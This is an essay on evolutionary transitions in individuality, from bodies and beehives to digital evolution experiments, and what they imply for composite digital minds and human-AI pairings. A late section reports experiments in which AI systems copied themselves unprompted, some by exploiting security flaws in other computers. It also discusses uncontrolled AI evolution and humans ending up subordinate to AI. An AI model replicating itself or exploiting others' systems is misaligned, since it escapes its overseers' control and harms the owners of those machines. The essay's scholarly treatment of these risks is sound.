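Evolution has joined separate living things into larger units several times, though it may never have joined brains. Your cells descend from single-celled organisms that lived and reproduced on their own, and the workers in a beehive descend from insects that raised their own young. Biologists call these changes evolutionary transitions in individuality, in which units that once reproduced separately become parts of a larger unit that reproduces as a whole. This is the most studied process by which independent units form a higher-level one, so it may tell us what would happen to the members of a composite mind.

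The evolutionary biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry listed eight "major transitions" in 1995. According to *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024), critics complained that the list lacked a single underlying theory, and researchers have since concentrated on transitions that produce a new population of individuals.

### Bodies and beehives

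A honeybee colony can be an individual in evolution for the same reason that a bee can. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) explains that colonies differ from one another and leave offspring colonies, which resemble their parent colonies because each descends from a single queen. Natural selection can therefore act on whole colonies as well as on bees and their cells.

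Biologists usually look for four conditions, and both bodies and beehives come close to meeting all of them. The first is shared reproduction. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry looked for units that could once replicate independently but can now do so only as parts of the whole. A liver cell can divide, but its genes reach the next generation only through the body's eggs or sperm. In a hive, the queen lays nearly all the eggs.

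The whole also has to suppress conflict among its parts. A cancer cell harms the body by multiplying, and a worker bee harms the hive in a similar way by laying her own eggs. Bodies destroy many damaged cells, and worker bees eat most of the eggs that other workers lay. Because a body starts from one cell, its cells have almost the same genes and little to gain from competing.

The remaining conditions are division of labour and mutual dependence. Muscle cells contract and nerve cells signal, and neither survives for long outside the body. A honeybee worker has a body built for helping and can't found a colony alone. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* treats this kind of irreversible bodily commitment as the main threshold in a transition, an idea it credits to the biologist Jacobus Boomsma.

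How a transition starts is harder to explain, because selection can't improve the way groups reproduce until groups reproduce. Rainey suggests that the environment can make groups reproduce before they evolve a way to do it themselves, which he calls ecological scaffolding. In his example, cells in a pond need oxygen from the surface and can stay there only by growing as mats around reeds. When a mat becomes too heavy and sinks, a cell from another mat drifts over and starts a new one on the empty reed. Mats now have offspring that resemble them, although no cell has evolved to bring this about. Cells that build durable mats do better in the long run than cells that just grow fast, and eventually the mats may evolve a way to reproduce without the reeds.

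Rainey's colleagues imposed a similar arrangement on communities of red and green bacteria, in which the green ones grew faster. Every two days, the researchers kept 30 of the 60 communities and used each to start two new ones. When they chose the 30 at random, green had taken over every community after 35 rounds, but when they kept the communities closest to an even mix, the mixture survived. Selection on the groups had overcome the advantage of the faster-growing cells. An operator who ran many groups of digital minds, deleted the worst half and copied the best would be selecting among groups in much the same way.

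Biologists distinguish "fraternal" transitions, which unite relatives, from "egalitarian" ones, which unite unrelated partners, such as the two microbes that formed the first complex cell. Combining a thousand copies of one digital mind would be a fraternal transition, and combining a thousand minds from different companies would be an egalitarian one. But copies of a mind might not cooperate as well as cells in a body do. If each copy aims to keep itself running, their aims differ because each is trying to preserve a different copy.

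### Why human societies fall short

Many biologists doubt that human societies have become individuals in this sense, even though people divide their labour and depend heavily on one another. Rainey doubts it mainly because societies don't produce offspring societies the way hives produce offspring hives. One society may expand and replace another, but he compares this to grey squirrels replacing red ones in parts of Britain.

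McShea (2023), in *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality*, distinguishes three ways to succeed under natural selection: lasting, growing (as a clump of aspen spreads over a hillside) and reproducing. He thinks that societies mostly last and grow, and that only selection through reproduction builds the complex adaptations we see in bodies and hives. Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, considers this the most serious of McShea's four objections.

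The others concern how societies are put together. A cell belongs to one organ, but a person may belong to a family, a tennis club and a university department whose members only partly overlap. People can change their roles, which are mostly a matter of behaviour, whereas a muscle cell can't become a neuron. There is also little sign that people have lost parts or abilities by living in societies. McShea admits that his judgments about human groups are impressionistic, since nobody has measured who interacts with whom and compared the pattern with the interactions in a body.

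Some researchers disagree. In *Human societal development*, Yohay Carmel judges societies by their size, their specialisation and how well their members can live without them, and finds a series of transitions, from the first farming settlements to empires and perhaps a single global network. Nejad Kourki grants that people have become much more dependent on one another, but replies that this can happen in a society that doesn't reproduce. That seems right, but it only settles whether societies are evolutionary individuals. A composite mind would also need its parts to depend on one another, but it might not need to reproduce.

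McShea also notes that if the walls between a fungus's cells break down and their contents flow freely, the fungus no longer has many cells, and that in colonies of marine invertebrates, division of labour tends not to arise where the members are very closely connected. Turning the dial that links our thousand minds to its highest setting might therefore merge them before they had taken on different jobs, producing a fusion rather than a composite.

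### Whether the parts stop being minds

When a transition succeeds, the parts tend to become simpler. McShea calls this a "complexity drain". The mitochondria in our cells descend from free-living bacteria but have lost most of their genes. Cells in highly integrated bodies have fewer internal parts than single-celled organisms, which must do everything for themselves.

*A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) suggests two reasons why units lose general abilities when they become parts of a larger individual. General abilities are wasteful in a unit that has only one job, and clever units are harder for the whole to control. Both reasons could apply to digital minds. Suppose each member of a composite spends 30% of its computing time on its own projects. If the members gave up those projects, hardware that ran ten composites could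 run fourteen. Operators who kept the composites that did the most work per machine would gradually end up with members that had no projects of their own.

If this went far enough, the thousand members would end up as something like neurons. The whole might be an excellent mind, but it would no longer be a composite one, because its parts would no longer be minds.

The evidence for this prediction is weaker than it looks. Cells and mitochondria did become simpler, but we can explain the behaviour of their free-living ancestors mechanically, without attributing beliefs or aims to them, so they probably had no minds to lose. Animal societies are a better test. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues report that social insects have specialised castes with smaller brains, and that brain size also declines in social mammals as groups become more closely related. Their paper gives no measurements for the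 insects, and a smaller brain could still support a simple mind.

Honeybees look like a counterexample. A forager learns which flowers are worth visiting, finds her way home over long distances and dances to tell other bees where the food is. The colony chooses between sites through competition among the dances. A hive is one of the clearest higher-level individuals we know of, yet its workers still seem to represent their surroundings and act on those representations. They have largely lost the ability to reproduce but kept the abilities they need to forage alone.

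So what the parts lose may depend on what the whole needs them to do. A composite would have a reason to keep its members as minds if it sent them out to negotiate or do research on their own, but not if it used each one only to pass on a signal.

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues regard human culture as an exception to the trend toward simpler parts. Language, norms and institutions let groups coordinate people without making them simpler, and people move freely between overlapping groups. But if McShea is right, human societies never completed a transition, so they aren't evidence that parts stay intelligent after one. People may have kept their general intelligence partly because no society has absorbed them completely.

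### Programs that evolved into groups

Natural transitions are rare and slow, so some researchers try to produce them in computers. In experiments by Heather Goldsby and colleagues, groups of programs occupied fixed compartments. A program could copy itself within its compartment, which enlarged the group, and once a group had completed enough computing tasks, one of its programs could start a new group elsewhere. This resembles how a body grows from a single cell, but the experimenters had built both levels, the program and the group, into the system.

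Moreno and Ofria (2021), in *Exploring Evolved Multicellular Life Histories in a Open-Ended Digital Evolution System*, removed the compartments. Each program occupies one square of a grid and collects a resource. It can use one unit to place an offspring on a neighbouring square, destroying whatever was there. The parent either keeps the offspring in its own group or expels it to start a new one. Programs can recognise members of their group, send them messages and share resources with them. Their code mutates, so these behaviours can evolve.

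Moreno and Ofria looked for three signs of a higher-level individual: resource sharing, a reproductive division of labour, and programs that destroy themselves for the group's benefit. In two of the four versions of the system they ran, compact, medium-sized groups collected more resources per member, while in the other two, every program received resources at the same rate regardless of its group's size or shape.

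In all four versions, programs evolved to share more with members of their group than with unrelated neighbours, even when those members weren't direct relatives. Programs in the interior of a group also reproduced less than those at its edge, where a birth was more likely to destroy an outsider. In two lineages, programs often destroyed themselves, which accounted for 2% of deaths in one and 15% in the other.

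The groups also evolved ways of reproducing. In one lineage, new groups appeared inside the parent group and replaced it from within. To test whether this helped, Moreno and Ofria disabled the instructions that produced it and had the altered programs compete with the originals, which won all 20 contests. In another lineage, they disabled the messages between programs, and the originals again won all 20.

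This is good evidence that restraint and cooperation can evolve among digital units without a reward for groups of a particular size. But the system gave the programs group labels that offspring could inherit, and it made old groups stop regrowing and collecting resources, so it supplied some of the scaffolding. None of the three marks measures whether the programs became simpler, which matters most here.

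Le, Watson and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Collective Reproduction via Evolving Neuronal Flocks*, provided less scaffolding. A small neural network steers each simulated agent around a flat space with predators in it. An agent with enough energy produces an offspring with a slightly altered network. Agents can act as workers or soldiers, and predators turn back when they meet three or more soldiers. Selection acts only on single agents, yet the agents formed a ring that grew and split into two rings, which drifted apart. One of these later split as well.

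Le and colleagues call this collective reproduction, which may be too generous, since a large drop of water also splits in two. Selection could act on rings only if their offspring inherited features that affect how well rings do. The first ring and its offspring had different ratios of soldiers to workers, which Le and colleagues explain by the number of predators nearby. That may be a sensible adjustment, but it isn't evidence of inheritance. Each agent could also still reproduce by itself.

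### Transitions as a kind of learning

The flocks raise the general question of what organises parts into a whole if selection at first acts only on the parts. In 2022, Richard Watson, Michael Levin and Christopher Buckley, who all worked on the flock simulation, proposed an answer that compares evolution to learning in a neural network.

Under one simple learning rule, a connection between two units grows stronger whenever both are active together. Without a teacher or any unit that tracks the whole network, the network can come to store patterns and complete them from a fragment. Watson and his colleagues argue that natural selection can change the relationships between organisms in a similar way. Suppose two kinds of bacteria both flourish when a pond is warm. Because they are common at the same times, a mutant of one kind that can feed on the other's waste will often find some, and will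 spread. This links the two kinds more closely, although selection has acted only on individual bacteria. An increase in one then tends to bring back the other.

Links of this kind produce a well-organised community, but an individual requires more. Watson and his colleagues think that the whole must respond in ways that don't break down into separate responses by its parts. The standard example from neural networks is XOR, the lamp that lights up when exactly one of two coins lands heads. Suppose each coin contributes separately. Heads on the first adds *a*, heads on the second adds *b*, and the lamp lights up if the total reaches *t*.

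1. With no heads, the lamp must stay off, so *t* is greater than 0.
2. With one head, it must light up, so *a* and *b* are each at least *t*.
3. With two heads, the total is then at least 2*t*, which is more than *t*, so the lamp lights up when it should be off.

No choice of numbers works, so the network needs extra units between the coins and the lamp that respond to combinations. Division of labour can have the same form. If two cells do well only when exactly one of them specialises in reproduction, each cell's best role depends on what the other does. Watson and his colleagues suggest that a new individual can evolve under the same conditions that let a network learn functions like this one.

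This is a hypothesis, and the parallel between the two processes doesn't prove that past transitions happened this way. It also doesn't imply that an evolving community thinks, since a system can store patterns without having beliefs or aims. But it suggests a way to build a composite mind. Engineers could lock the code of the thousand members and train only the links between them, until the group responded to combinations of what its members knew. Evolution can't protect the members in this way while it changes their relationships.

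### Humans and AI as one individual

Rainey thinks that humans and AI could undergo an egalitarian transition. He says this would only require a rule that every child receives an AI device with the contents of the parents' devices copied onto it. Human-device pairs would then vary, produce offspring pairs and resemble their parents, so selection could act on the pairs. He expects people to become more and more dependent on their devices as a result. Rainey says the devices differ from the tools people have always inherited, such as hammers, because they learn from their owners and change what the owners do next.

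Rainey compares three possibilities in a later article, *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026). AI systems might last for a long time and influence which people have children, without reproducing. They might reproduce as separate lineages and form partnerships with people. Or they might pass from parents to children, as in his earlier proposal. He thinks the third is the clearest candidate for a transition that begins with something a lineage has made for itself. Only the first resembles today's language models, and it would not create a new individual by itself. Rainey and Michael Hochberg argued in 2025 that such lasting systems could still act as scaffolds for a transition, an idea that the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* describes as speculative.

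Rainey also warns that the partner that starts a transition may not end up in control. Two microbes formed the first complex cell, and one gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, while the other became the mitochondrion. Humans made AI, but selection on the pair would not depend on which partner made the other, so humans could end up in a subordinate role like the mitochondrion's.

The proposal about devices fails a test that Rainey applies to gut microbes. He says that people and their microbes would evolve as units if babies got their microbes only from their mothers and never picked up others later. A company, however, can send the same update to every AI device overnight and erase whatever differences families had passed on. Selection on the pairs would also be slow, since ten human generations take about 250 years, far longer than any AI system has existed. A rule about devices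 could start soon, as Rainey says, but it might not produce much evolution before the technology changed completely.

Rainey's example of businesses avoids the second problem. Firms compete but don't normally reproduce. If a firm's routines, records and ways of making decisions were stored in an AI system, someone could copy the system to a new place, where it would recruit new staff and run a similar firm. Copies could multiply within months, and competition would favour the firms that copied themselves most reliably. Rainey expects such firms to select and train people to comply with the AI's routines, which would be an early form of the simplification seen in cells. This is the closest of these proposals to a composite with many minds in it.

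### AI systems evolving without us

In *Evolvable AI: Threats of a new major transition in evolution* (April 2026), Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Szathmáry, who helped found the study of major transitions, warn that AI systems may soon undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish a "breeder" setting, in which people choose which systems to copy, from an "ecosystem" setting, in which the systems copy themselves and compete without control.

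The philosopher Maarten Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous, but thinks the article overstates how close we are to it. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit prompt, and others in which they did so by exploiting security flaws in other computers. They concede that this copying isn't yet a result of evolution, but argue that when the harm could be as serious as the collapse of society, we should act before we are certain.

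This last argument may be a good reason for regulation, but it doesn't show that Boudry is wrong about timing. Evolution requires copies that differ in heritable ways that affect how well they spread, and a program that copies itself exactly meets only part of this requirement. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, support the warning but complain that nobody has said how to measure when a system is evolvable enough to need controls.

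A fully evolving population of AI systems would not in itself be a transition in individuality, any more than a pond full of free-living microbes is. The systems would also have to form groups that reproduce. Researchers at the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research expect selection on AI systems to increase their cognitive capacity. If the systems then became parts of reproducing groups, selection on the groups might reduce that capacity again.

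### One individual without one mind

Becoming one evolutionary individual is not enough to become one mind, since an oak tree is an evolutionary individual but probably has no mind. It is also not necessary, at least for each particular mind. A mule has a mind but is almost always sterile, so it leaves no line of offspring for selection to act on.

In animals, individuality and minds came about through different changes. The transition from cells to bodies produced organisms that reproduce as wholes, many of which never evolved a nervous system. Barron, Halina and Klein (2023), in *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, describe five later transitions that made new kinds of thinking possible by changing how nervous systems were organised. These changes took place inside animals that were already individuals. The liver and the heart belong to the same individual as the brain and depend completely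 on that individual, but neither has become a mind or needed to.

A designed composite mind might never reproduce, but some form of selection might still affect it. Engineers could build a single one, then repair it and replace its members for centuries. The simulations in *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* are meant to show that a population can evolve even if its members only persist or disappear. McShea doubts that this kind of selection builds much complexity, but a composite mind could get its complexity from its designers.

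The composite's members would then be under less pressure to become simple, because no rival composites with parts that use fewer resources would be multiplying and displacing it. The pressure would return if the composite worked so well that its owners started to copy it, keep the most efficient copies and delete the rest.
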